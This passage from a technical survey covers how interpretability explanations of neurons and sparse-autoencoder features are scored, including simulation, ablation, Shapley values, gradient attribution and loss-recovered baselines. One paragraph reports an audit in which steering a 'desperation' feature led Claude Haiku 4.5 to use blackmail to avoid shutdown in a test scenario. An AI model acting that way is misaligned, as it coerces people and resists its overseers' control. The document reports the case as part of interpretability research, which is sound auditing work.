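To look for false alarms, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each. To look for misses, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had the language model judge whether the explanation covered it. They checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. Precision, the share of text matching the explanation on which the neuron was active, was 0.64. Recall (also called sensitivity), the share of the neuron's active text that the explanation covered, was 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56. Randomly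 paired neurons and explanations scored 0, so the explanations carried information.

The explanation for one neuron was "days of the week". The neuron was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Among these neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so a higher score didn't predict a more accurate explanation. But every neuron in the sample had already scored between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow weakens any correlation. The test is also strict because it counts any activation above zero as active, whereas the original score is a correlation, which depends mainly on strong activations. Even so, a precision of 0.64 for the best 0.6% of explanations is poor.

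Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons carry the concepts in their explanations to the output. For a neuron explained as "years", the model would read "The year after 2023 is", but with the neuron's activation set to the value it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. In general, with b the text the model reads and s the text that supplies the neuron's value z, the test requires

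output(b, with the neuron set to z) = output(s)

The score is the share of text pairs for which this holds. They ran the test on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming capitals, chosen to match common concepts in the explanations. They changed neurons in groups because few people would expect one neuron among thousands to hold a concept alone. They started with the neurons that the original scores ranked as best explained by the concept.

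On most tasks, the neurons with the best scores had no more effect than neurons picked at random, with number-related explanations the exception. A simpler ranking, which selected neurons that were active on the concept's tokens and inactive on the other tokens in the test text, did far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. Activation patterns can therefore be a good guide to causal effect when measured on the relevant text. The audit is thus stronger evidence against GPT-4's explanations, and the sampling behind their scores, than against using activations at all.

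The test also sets a higher standard for the explanations than Bills and colleagues did. An explanation of when a neuron is active can be correct even if the neuron plays only a minor part in how the model handles years. Ablation scoring measures only whether the predicted activations have the same effect on the model as the neuron's real ones.

### The method in vision models

Oikarinen and Weng applied simulation to image classifiers, where it takes much less computation. Their explanations are weighted lists of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …. The simulator is SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each image, it estimates the probability that each concept is present, and the predicted activation is the weighted sum of these probabilities. Since SigLIP needs to process each image only once, they could test every explanation on 10,000 images,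 whereas Bills and colleagues used about ten passages.

They also changed the ablation score to use the classifier's loss:

ablation score = 1 − Σ |L_simulated − L_original| / Σ |L_mean − L_original|

The sums run over images. Because of the absolute values, a replacement that improves the classifier's prediction on an image counts against the explanation as much as one that harms it.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that, on ResNet-50, its explanations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, about twice the best earlier method's 0.19. Their ablation score averaged only 0.073, compared with about 0.02 or less for the earlier methods. On this evidence, the best explanations removed about 7% of the damage caused by fixing a neuron at its mean.

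The paper finds a "clear quadratic relationship" between the two scores, as expected from the argument about unexplained variance. If the change in loss is proportional to the error in the activation, which should be roughly true for small errors, the ablation score should be about 1 − √(1 − ρ²). For the average correlation of 0.377, this formula gives 0.074, and the measured score was 0.073. The paper's other method had an average correlation of 0.292, for which the formula gives 0.044, and the measured score was 0.043. For the earlier methods, the formula gives scores that are too low, probably because a few well-explained neurons raise the average. If the formula also holds for higher correlations, an ablation score of 0.5 would require a correlation of about 0.87.

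### Replacing a whole layer

Scoring neurons one at a time can't measure how much of a layer the explanations cover together. While predictions replace one neuron's activations, the others keep their exact values, and some may carry the same information. "Towards Monosemanticity" (Bricken et al.) proposes avoiding this by replacing everything in the layer with predictions at once.

For each token, the simulator reads the explanation of every feature in the dictionary and predicts its strength. Writing ŝ_i for the predicted strength of feature i, the replacement activation is

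x_explained = b + Σ ŝ_i d_i

This is the ordinary SAE reconstruction with predicted strengths in place of the encoder's. Splicing it in gives a loss of L_explained. The score for this explanation substitution takes the same form as loss recovered:

explanation score = 1 − (L_explained − L_original) / (L_ablated − L_original)

The score can be negative, since wrong predictions may harm the model's performance more than removing the layer would. Even a low error rate could cause this. With 4,096 features, a simulator that wrongly predicted activity for 1% of them would add about 40 unwanted directions to every token's activation.

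The score splits neatly into a part for the dictionary and a part for the words:

explanation score = loss recovered × (L_ablated − L_explained) / (L_ablated − L_reconstructed)

The second factor is the share of the reconstruction's benefit that remains when values predicted from the explanations replace the encoder's values. In the Gemma-7B example, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.5717 nats recovered 80% of the loss. If using the predicted values raised the loss to 2.6299 nats, half of that benefit would remain, and the explanation score would be 40%.

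Reporting both factors is useful because a better dictionary raises the first, whereas better explanations (or a better simulator) raise the second. EleutherAI's whole-layer experiments on Gemma 2 9B isolate the second factor by treating the model's performance with the SAE's reconstruction as the ceiling. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) applies the same idea to a transcoder, replacing its encoder with a language model that reads the explanations.

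### Is a low score the simulator's fault?

A low explanation score can mean that the explanations are bad or that the simulator can't apply good ones. Bills and colleagues had reason to worry about this, since their simulations improved with larger simulators, but even GPT-4 did worse than people in human evaluations.

One remedy is to use a stronger simulator and see whether the score rises. Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the objection presumably has less force against a simulator built today. Vague explanations would still cause some failures, though, because they don't specify what to predict. Huang and colleagues cite the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", which is even looser. A better simulator might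 guess the intended meaning more often, but it is fair to blame the explanation for a low score in these cases.

The simulator can also be trained for the task. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used a simulator trained on existing SAE feature labels. Given the published labels for features of Llama-3.1-8B, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the true activations. When they instead gave each feature the label of the most similar feature in their training set, the correlation was still 0.34, so the correct label added only about 0.1. The simulator may miss fine distinctions, or neighbouring features may have similar labels. The second explanation has some support, because a language model judge rated the borrowed labels' similarity to the correct ones at 0.585 out of 1 on average.

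People can also act as simulators, which seems the most direct test if the aim is for people to understand the model. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues ran what they describe as the first crowd-sourced study to score explanations by correlation. This is expensive because raters make mistakes and must rate weakly activating inputs as well as strong ones, but better sampling and error correction cut the cost about 60-fold. Rating a whole layer would still be infeasible, since a 100-token passage would need about 410,000 judgements for 4,096 features. Human ratings are more useful for checking a model simulator on a small sample of features.

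A simulator can also make a score too high. If the same model writes and reads the explanations, they might contain a code that people can't follow, or the model might make the same error about a concept both times. Oikarinen and Weng therefore argue that the explainer and the simulator should be different models. Bills and colleagues checked for a hidden code by asking people to compare explanations, and found that people preferred those with higher scores. Fitting the scale of the predictions to the true activations also adds information that isn't in the explanation, although only two numbers per neuron in Oikarinen and Weng's method.

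One guard against such inflation is a control in which the simulator gets no explanation, or another feature's. Any score it still achieves didn't come from the feature's own explanation. The correction can be large. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect a concept from the activations of several neurons together. With the 16 neurons whose explanations best matched the concept, F1 was 0.73, only slightly above the 0.69 from 16 random neurons. With a single neuron, the gap was much wider, 0.60 against 0.29.

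But this control can't settle the original objection. If the explanations score no better than blanks, the cause could be either the explanations or the simulator. Finding out which requires units whose correct explanation is already known. Atkinson and Feucht describe how the developers of MAIA, an automated interpretability system, built synthetic neurons with known labels to test its explanations. The same neurons would also test a simulator, because bad predictions from a label known to be correct must come from the simulator.

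### Explanations of what a feature does

Explanations could score perfectly under substitution by predicting only when features are active, because the rest of the model would still compute the features' effects. Several recent papers use interventions to study those effects.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an output score. It starts from a list of tokens that the feature's direction should promote, which one gets by applying the model's final output step directly to that direction. The researchers then force the feature to a high strength and see whether those tokens become more likely. They compute

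P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

before and after the intervention, where p is the probability of a token from the list, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the change in P. In two Gemma 2 models, features in early layers tended to have activations that matched their inputs well, while high output scores appeared in later layers. Describing when a feature is active therefore seems to suit early layers better than late ones. The token list takes the place of a written explanation here, partly because of the errors that Huang and colleagues found. The intervention is also strong, so the score is better evidence of what a feature can do than of what it usually does.

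*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) generates explanations by intervening on the model. It gives a vision-language model a blank white image, adds a feature's direction to the image encoder's activations, and prompts the model to describe the image. The description therefore comes from the feature's effect on the model rather than from images that activate the feature.

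Li and colleagues train language models to predict the results of interventions. For example, the target model reads "Paris is the capital of", but with part of its internal state taken from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The trained model has to predict whether the answer will change and, if so, to what. Running the target model shows whether the prediction was right, so no simulator is needed. But each prediction covers only one intervention on one text, so a high success rate can't be converted into a share of the loss explained.

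## Scoring features one at a time by their contribution to the loss

A whole-layer score doesn't show which explanations are good. If splicing in predicted strengths recovers 40% of the loss, the shortfall could come from bad explanations of a few heavily used features or from small errors in thousands of them. Assigning each feature a share of the loss and scoring its explanation against that share would distinguish these cases. The shares would also serve as weights, since a poor explanation of a feature that the model barely uses does little harm. This requires a definition of a feature's share, and the obvious definitions give different results.

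### Importance as a chosen weight

The notion of feature importance comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an earlier Anthropic study of very small networks. The researchers generated artificial inputs with known features and trained each network to compress the inputs into fewer dimensions and then rebuild them. The training loss was

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where x_i is the strength of feature i in the input x, x′_i is the network's reconstruction of it, and I_i is the feature's importance. The experimenters chose the importances themselves. In one setup with 20 features and five dimensions they set I_i = 0.7^i, so the tenth feature counted for about 4% as much as the first. A linear network gave one dimension to each of the five most important features and dropped the rest.

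This loss divides exactly into one part per feature, but a language model's loss doesn't, because it depends only on the probabilities of tokens. Features still differ in how useful they are to a real network. For example, a detector for floppy ears is useful to an image classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart. Nobody sets a feature's usefulness in advance, so researchers have to measure it.

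In 2023, Bricken and colleagues suggested that one might formalise a feature's importance as its "independent loss contribution" and then ask how much of the feature an interpretation recovers. They warned of "significant conceptual issues" and gave no formula.

### A recovery score for a single feature

The natural way to formalise the suggestion is to apply the loss-recovered formula to one feature:

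recovery of feature i = (L_without i − L_simulated i) / (L_without i − L_original)

L_without i is the loss after ablating the feature on every token. L_simulated i is the loss when the simulator's prediction replaces the feature's true strength and the rest of the activation is unchanged. The denominator is the feature's importance, which is the rise in loss from removing it. If the loss is 2.0000 nats normally, 2.0010 without the feature and 2.0004 with predicted strengths, the explanation recovers 60% of the feature's contribution. The score closely resembles the ablation score that OpenAI's researchers used for single neurons, but it uses loss instead of divergence and ablates to zero instead of to the mean.

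The score is undefined when the denominator is zero and unreliable when it is close to zero. Of the 4,096 features in the main dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied, 168 were not active on any of 100 million examples. Removing one of these features changes nothing, so its score is zero divided by zero. Another 292 were active on fewer than one example in a million. When the denominator is tiny, small errors change the score a lot. If removing a feature raises the loss by 0.0001 nats and mispredicting it raises the loss by 0.0003, the score is −200%, even though both changes are negligible.

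The denominator can also be negative, because some features make the model's predictions worse. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing one feature raised this to 0.403, so the loss on that token fell from 1.05 to 0.91 nats and the feature's importance was about −0.14. If a simulator's mistakes happened to raise the probability further, to 0.45, the explanation would score about −77%, even though the model's prediction would be the best of the three.

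Removing a feature can hurt some predictions and improve others, as with the Arabic feature. These effects can also cancel, so a feature that matters a lot to the model's behaviour could have an average importance near zero. Using KL divergence instead of loss solves this, because changes on different tokens can't cancel.

We can also partly fix the problem of tiny denominators by dividing the sum of the numerators by the sum of the denominators, instead of averaging the features' percentages. Features that hardly affect the loss then have little effect on the score. But this treats the sum of the features' importances as their total contribution, which is often wrong.

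### Contributions that don't add up

Suppose two features do nearly the same job. The loss is 2.0 nats with both present, 2.1 with either one alone and 3.0 with neither, so together they lower the loss by 1.0. Removing either one from the full model raises the loss by only 0.1, because the other is still present, so importances measured by removal sum to 0.2. Adding either one to a model with neither lowers the loss by 0.9, so importances measured by addition sum to 1.8.

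Now suppose two features are useful only together. The loss is 2.0 with both and 3.0 otherwise. Removing either one raises the loss by 1.0, so the removal effects sum to 2.0, twice what the pair contributes. Adding either one alone leaves the loss at 3.0, so the addition effects sum to 0.

| | Redundant pair | Pair useful only together |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with both features | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Loss with one feature | 2.1 | 3.0 |
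| Loss with neither feature | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Joint contribution | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum of removal effects | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Sum of addition effects | 1.8 | 0 |
| Sum of Shapley values | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These sums differ from the joint contribution by the interaction between the features, which is the joint contribution minus what each feature contributes alone. The interaction is 1.0 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8 for the redundant pair and 1.0 for the other pair. With two features, the removal effects always sum to the joint contribution plus the interaction, and the addition effects to the joint contribution minus the interaction. The sums differ because each feature's removal effect includes the whole interaction and its addition effect includes none of it, not because either method is in error.

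Interactions between features also mean that individual recovery scores don't determine how well the explanations work together. Suppose each explanation correctly predicts its feature on 90% of the relevant tokens and misses it on the rest. Each feature then scores 90% individually in both examples. If the misses are independent and predictions replace both features at once, the loss for the redundant pair is 2.028, so the explanations together recover 97% of the joint contribution. For the pair that is useful only together, the loss is 2.19 and the explanations recover 81%.

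Redundancy seems to be common in real networks. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) cites evidence that researchers can prune models, or train smaller ones to imitate them, without losing much performance. It argues that ablation methods probably miss many more relevant components than people expect. Some components have an effect only after another is removed, so ablating them one at a time wouldn't reveal that effect.

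### Shapley values and copied features

There is a standard way to make the shares add up. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. Here the players are features. One starts with none of them, adds them in a random order, and credits each with the fall in loss at the moment it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders:

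φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [L(S) − L(S ∪ {i})]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. L(S) is the loss when only the features in S are present, n is the number of features, and the factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the redundant pair, whichever feature joins first gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.1. Each comes first in half the orders, so both have a Shapley value of 0.5. For the pair that is useful only together, the feature that joins second gets all the credit, so both also have a value of 0.5. The values always sum to the joint contribution, because the credits in each order sum to it.

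Since both pairs get the same values, Shapley values can't distinguish redundant features from features that only contribute together. Deleting one feature of the redundant pair would barely raise the loss, but deleting one feature of the other pair would remove everything the two contribute. Anyone who wants to edit the model needs to know which kind of pair they have.

Shapley values also depend on how the dictionary divides the model into features. Suppose features A and B are fully redundant, so the loss is 2.0 if at least one is present and 3.0 if neither is. Whichever is added first gets credit for the whole reduction of 1.0, so averaged over both orders, each gets a share of 1/2. If a different dictionary represents B as two copies, either of which is enough to keep the loss at 2.0, then each of the three features comes first in a third of the orders, and A's share falls to 1/3. With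 nine copies of B it would fall to 1/10. The model and the direction that represents A are the same in every case. Removal effects don't help either, because removing any one of these redundant features leaves the loss unchanged.

Larger dictionaries split features, but not every split causes this problem. If the two parts of B are active on different tokens, only one of them is active alongside A on any given token, and A keeps its share of 1/2. Of the three base64 features that Bricken and colleagues examined, one was active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits, which is a harmless split. The third was active on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, so it might well overlap with the other two.

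Counting the copies of B as a single player would restore A's share, but somebody would have to decide which features are copies of each other. Shapley values also give much of their weight to sets in which a large part of the dictionary is missing, and the loss for such a set depends on how the model handles activations unlike any it normally produces. Computing the values exactly would require measuring the loss for every possible set of features, so in practice researchers have to sample the sets.

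### How far real features depart from addition

If real features hardly interacted, the choice of definition would matter much less. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much they do. On each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and one token, and removed random subsets of them while keeping the rest of the activation fixed. For each subset they recorded a number describing the model's behaviour, such as the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. They then fitted an additive model,

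behaviour ≈ θ_0 + Σ θ_i

where the sum runs over the features still present. Finally, they checked how much of the variation in behaviour this left unexplained on subsets they hadn't used for fitting. With all four combinations weighted equally, the redundant pair in the table would leave 24% unexplained, and the other pair 33%.

The typical unexplained share was between 1.5% and 8.2% for six behaviours in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, measured at one fairly late layer of each model. At earlier layers it was often between 11% and 32%. Features at later layers have less remaining computation in which to interact, although the unexplained share still reached 26% at one late layer of Llama-3.1 8B on a simple copying task.

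Some of this additivity comes from the directions the SAE learned. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that had the same total and spanned the same part of activation space. The mixtures interacted more than the original contributions in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was 12% with mixtures and 2.2% with the SAE's features. This supports assigning separate contributions to SAE features. Reconstruction error barely predicted how often the additive model would get the direction of a change wrong.

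Removal effects can be far from proper shares even when a fit leaves little of the variation unexplained, because each feature interacts with many others and the effects accumulate. Suppose 16 features have equal average contributions, every pair interacts by the same amount, and interactions account for the unexplained 5% of the variation. The effects of removing each feature from the full set then sum to −0.26 times the joint contribution if the pairs are redundant, and 2.26 times if they reinforce each other. This is an extreme case, since real interactions have mixed signs and partly cancel.

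Interactions were much larger when Ma and colleagues added features to a model at many layers at once. They measured the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B on 1,400 multiple-choice questions under 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions. The additive model left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including a term for every pair of directions still left 39%.

### Estimating importance from gradients

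Removing features one at a time takes a separate forward pass for each feature, and a dictionary may have millions. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the loss changes as the activation moves in any direction. Removing feature i moves the activation by −f_i(x) d_i, so the estimated rise in loss is

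L_without i − L_original ≈ −f_i(x) × (d_i · ∇_x L)

One backward pass computes the gradient and gives this estimate for every feature at once. Bricken and colleagues used a simpler version for their one-layer model, multiplying a feature's strength by its direct effect on the logit of the token that came next and ignoring the normalisation steps.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such estimates to find the features behind particular behaviours of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", using as their metric m the difference between the log-probabilities of "are" and "is". The quantity they wanted for each feature was its indirect effect, meaning the change in m when the feature takes its value from the other input and the rest of the model responds. Attribution patching estimates this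 as

indirect effect ≈ ∇_a m · (a_patch − a_clean)

where a_clean is the feature's value on the original input and a_patch its value on the other. This is a straight-line approximation and works well if m is nearly linear between the two values.

The gradient estimate can be badly wrong for redundant features. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and two features each add 5 to the logit of the right one. With both features present, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or 0.00005 nats, and the loss curve is almost flat. The gradient therefore predicts that removing one feature will raise the loss by only 0.0002, when the actual rise is 0.0067, about 30 times as much. Removing both raises the loss by 0.69, far more than the two individual effects combined.

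Integrated gradients reduce the approximation error by measuring the gradient at several points between the two values and averaging:

indirect effect ≈ (1/N) Σ_α ∇_a m(α) · (a_patch − a_clean)

where ∇_a m(α) is the gradient a fraction α of the way along the path. Marks and colleagues used ten points. With enough points, the estimate for a single feature matches its true removal effect, which would be 0.0067 in the example. If both features move to zero together, each gets 0.35, and the two estimates sum to the full 0.69. Integrated gradients can thus give estimates that add up, but the estimates depend on which features move together.

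Simple attribution patching accurately estimated the effects of most SAE features in Pythia-70M, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients did much better. Marks and colleagues ranked units using integrated gradients and found that fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In Arora and colleagues' study of a similar task in another model, better-chosen neurons matched SAE features, so the apparent advantage of a set of units can depend on how well one estimates their importance.

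Attention can also make gradient estimates inaccurate. A model may attend so strongly to one token that a small change to the query or key vectors, which determine the attention weights, makes almost no difference. The gradient is then close to zero, even though a large change would redirect attention to another token. *AtP* (2024) computes the actual change in the attention weights and uses gradients only for the rest of the model, so it misses far fewer important components.

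Another option is to correct for curvature only in the components where the straight-line estimate is unreliable. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) flags 7% of components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting only these reduced the median error by 10%, 24% and 30% respectively. Most of the error remained, so it is still worth checking the most important features by removing them.

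### Features that are active but don't matter

Guo and colleagues studied the common practice of finding features whose activity correlates with a behaviour and then intervening on them. In the Turkish example, which they picked after seeing their overall results, the feature whose removal noticeably changed the answer's probability ranked 23rd. Removing the top-ranked feature altered the activation four times as much but barely changed the probability.

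They prove that activations and outputs recorded on ordinary text generally can't determine the effect of an intervention. Suppose two features always have equal strength, and the model uses only the second. The first feature predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output. Recorded data can't reveal this because the two features never differ in them, but gradients can because they measure the model's response to a change that never occurs in the data.

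Guo and colleagues compared gradient estimates with predictions from linear probes, which are simple regressions of the output on a feature's activity, across four models and eleven tasks. When they removed single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, partly because it uses only the last token. It therefore predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens, and the comparison counts that prediction as wrong.

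The gradient estimates are also accurate only over a limited range. They matched the effects of small changes almost exactly, and nearly all still had the right sign when the added strength equaled the feature's highest observed value. At five times that strength, most were off by more than half of the actual effect.

Shapley values have the same weakness if they are computed for a model other than the one being explained. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained classifiers to detect the sentiment of film reviews from SAE features of GPT-2 small. They estimated each feature's contribution to a classifier's output with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, and with two gradient methods. For their non-linear classifier, the correlations between the three methods' rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The rankings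 correlated only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the features' measured effects on GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful", and the methods didn't predict the direction of those effects at all.

The low correlations are weak evidence against Shapley values of the model's own loss, because the Shapley values in this experiment divide up a classifier's output and the interventions were on GPT-2. The correlations also come from one small model and one task, so they may not generalise. They are stronger evidence that agreement between attribution methods can't replace intervening on the model, since the methods may all be wrong in the same way.

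A feature's importance also varies between prompts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary work on two features of a cross-layer transcoder that were both active on the word "green" and promoted similar tokens. Both were also active when a model read "What is the color of grass?" Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change it. When the question was "What is the hex value of green?", suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). A single importance score for each feature, averaged over ordinary text, would not show that the two matter for different questions.

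Anthropic then tested whether better descriptions would help. The researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5. Given only the passages that activated each feature most, Opus averaged 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes lowered the average to 0.446, and adding the later features it connects to lowered it to 0.355. There were only ten groups, and they were deliberately hard.

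### Importance for a stated task

Importance can still be a useful idea. The effect of removing a feature has a definite value once one states the text, the metric, the replacement value and what else is present. Treating these effects as shares of a total causes problems, but many uses of importance don't need a total.

In one such use, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it learned to rely on gender. They ranked features by their estimated effect on the classifier's output, had a person judge which of the influential ones were irrelevant to profession, and removed those. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The estimates were needed only to find features with large effects on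 one task, so their sum didn't matter.

Anthropic describes a similar use in auditing. Its researchers tested several features related to "desperation" in Claude Haiku 4.5 with a scenario in which an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one of these features, when added, made the model resort to blackmail instead of refusing. This is useful to an auditor because it identifies a feature that can cause the behaviour in that scenario, but it doesn't show how much the feature contributes to the model's behaviour in normal use.

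A reasonable practice would be to report a feature's removal effect alongside its recovery score, and to leave out the percentage where the effect is too small to measure reliably. Measuring the addition effect too would show whether the feature's contribution depends heavily on other features. If removing a feature raises the loss by 0.1 nats but adding it alone lowers the loss by 0.9, another feature probably makes much of the same contribution. The researcher can then look for that feature and score the two explanations together, by splicing in both sets of predictions and comparing the loss with the loss when both features are removed. A group score doesn't require dividing the credit among the group's features. Interactions between groups remain, and they disappear entirely only when the group is the whole dictionary, which gives the whole-layer score again.

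## What the percentage of loss recovered is measured against

Scoring a whole dictionary at once avoids dividing the credit among its features, but the score still depends on which ablation counts as 0%. Loss recovered compares how much a reconstruction raises the model's loss with how much an ablation raises it, so a more destructive ablation gives the same reconstruction a higher percentage. Researchers disagree about which ablation to use, and the choice can turn a poor score into an excellent one.

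### One reconstruction, three scores

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, splicing in an SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3, and setting the activation to zero raises it to 13. The reconstruction adds 1 nat and the ablation adds 11, so the SAE recovers 1 − 1/11 of the loss, or 91%. With the same model and SAE, a gentler ablation that raises the loss only to 5 would give a score of 1 − 1/3, or 67%, and one that raises it to 3.5 would give 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%.

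The altered model performs equally badly in all three cases. A 1-nat rise in loss means that the geometric mean of its probabilities for the correct token has fallen to 37% of what it was. A weaker language model with a loss of 3 would also score 91% on the first scale, although it explains nothing about how the better model works.

The baseline matters much less when researchers compare two dictionaries at the same place in the same model, because it doesn't change which one ranks higher. If the model's original loss is 2, an SAE that raises it to 2.5 adds half as much loss as one that raises it to 3, whichever ablation sets the baseline. But a more destructive ablation makes the gap look smaller. Against a baseline loss of 13, the two SAEs score 95% and 91%, and against 3.5 they score 67% and 33%.

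Published scores often cluster near the top in this way. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a loss recovered between 0.956 and 0.970 for six SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. The worst leaves 4.4% of the loss unrecovered and the best 3.0%, so if they share a baseline, the worst adds almost 50% more to the model's loss than the best does. Comparing the unrecovered shares, or simply the losses, is therefore more informative.

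### Why the site matters

An ablation's effect depends heavily on what it removes. Setting one MLP's output to zero stops that MLP from adding anything to the residual stream, but the other layers' contributions remain. In Gemma-7B, zeroing the layer-20 MLP raised the loss by only 0.1455 nats.

Zeroing the residual stream itself removes everything the model has computed up to that point, including which tokens were in the input. The later layers receive the same vector whatever the text was, so the model makes the same prediction for every text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform guess has a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats. The ablated model's loss can be even higher, because an all-zero residual stream never occurred in training and the model may assign high probability to wrong tokens. The baseline of 13 nats in the example comes from this kind of ablation.

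The same increase in loss therefore gets very different scores at different sites. A reconstruction that raised the loss by 0.1 nats would recover 31% of the loss at the Gemma MLP, but 99% in a residual stream where zeroing adds 10 nats.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for distrusting the score in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss against zero ablation. The main dictionary in "Towards Monosemanticity" recovered 79%, but it was trained on an MLP's activations, so the two numbers don't show that the GPT-4 dictionary is better. The GPT-4 dictionary does rather badly on another measure, based on training compute.

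Zero ablation is still common. Mendoza-Smith used it for residual streams in 2026. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), which proposes an SAE made of several specialised parts, also uses it, and treats a higher score as a sign that the SAE has captured the features most important to the model's predictions. That may be right when two SAEs are compared at the same site and against the same baseline, but a high score alone doesn't show this.

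Switching from loss to KL divergence doesn't solve the problem, since KL recovered also divides by the damage from an ablation.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Zero ablation is at least easy to specify, whereas mean ablation requires choosing which texts to average over. Mean ablation usually raises the loss less, especially in the residual stream, because the average keeps what all the activations have in common. A reconstruction with the same loss therefore gets a lower score. Shi and colleagues warn that scores computed with the two baselines aren't comparable.

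The choice of texts determines what the average leaves in place. Averaging over very similar sentences keeps the grammar they share and removes only what differs between them. This is useful for studying one task, because the ablated model still processes a normal sentence and lacks only the information the task needs. Averaging over general web text would keep much less.

Resampled ablation replaces the activation with the one the model computed on another text, chosen at random. *Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 paper from Redwood Research on a method for testing interpretations, argues for resampled ablation in its appendix and raises three objections to zero and mean ablation.

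One problem with replacing activations with zero or their mean is that the model may never produce those values itself. If the real activations form a ring, for example, their mean lies in the empty middle, and training didn't determine how the later layers respond there.

The model's response to the ablation may then raise or lower the score for irrelevant reasons. Suppose a model predicts a number, and its predictions rise when one of its components is set to its mean value. This ablation makes the component look helpful on data where the model already guesses too high, but improves the model on data where it guesses too low. This can happen in language models too. Mean ablation lowered the loss at one attention layer of Gemma-7B, so the percentage has no sensible 0% point there.

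Redwood's last objection is that replacing a component's output with a constant value can hide how much the model relies on that component. They imagine a model that normally uses components M1 and M2, but has learned to switch to M3 when M2 outputs zero. Zeroing M2 triggers the switch, so performance barely falls and M2 looks unimportant. If M2's output is instead replaced with its activation on another text, the model keeps using M2 and performance falls sharply.

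A similar choice affected Gurnee's comparison of SAE errors with random vectors. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* cites follow-up work in which the gap between SAE errors and the comparison vector disappeared when that vector pointed along the difference between two real activations. This fits the suspicion that random directions were too easy a comparison.

These are good reasons to use resampling when testing whether a component matters, but weaker ones for using it to set the 0% point of loss recovered. A resampled activation supplies wrong information, which can be worse than supplying none.

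Suppose half of all texts continue with token A and half with token B, and a model gives the right token a probability of 0.99. Its loss is 0.01 nats. A model with no information about the text would do best by giving each token 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. With a resampled activation, the original model gives the wrong token 0.99 half the time, and its average loss is 2.31. A reconstruction with a loss of 0.5 recovers 28% of the loss measured against the uninformed guess and 79% measured against resampling. On the resampling scale, the uninformed guess recovers 70%.

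### Causal scrubbing and the bracket checker

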